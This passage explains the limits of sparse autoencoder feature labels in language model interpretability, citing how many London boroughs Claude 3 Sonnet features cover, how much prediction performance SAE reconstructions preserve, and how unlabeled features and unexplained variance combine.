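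Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their dictionary of 34 million features, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough. Several broader features together may still identify a borough without its own feature. But no label would mention that borough, and a count of good and bad labels would not reveal that its feature is missing.

Besides measuring unexplained variance, researchers can test how much worse a model's predictions become when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Bricken and colleagues did this for the 512 neurons in their one-layer model. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 features, preserved 79% of the neurons' contribution to the predictions, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They warn that such percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because each further gain may require many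 more features than the one before.

Features without good labels and variance the SAE fails to reconstruct both reduce what the labels cover, and their effects multiply. A 16,384-feature SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B reconstructs about 69% of the variance. If features with good labels accounted for half of that reconstruction, the labels would cover about 34% of the variance.
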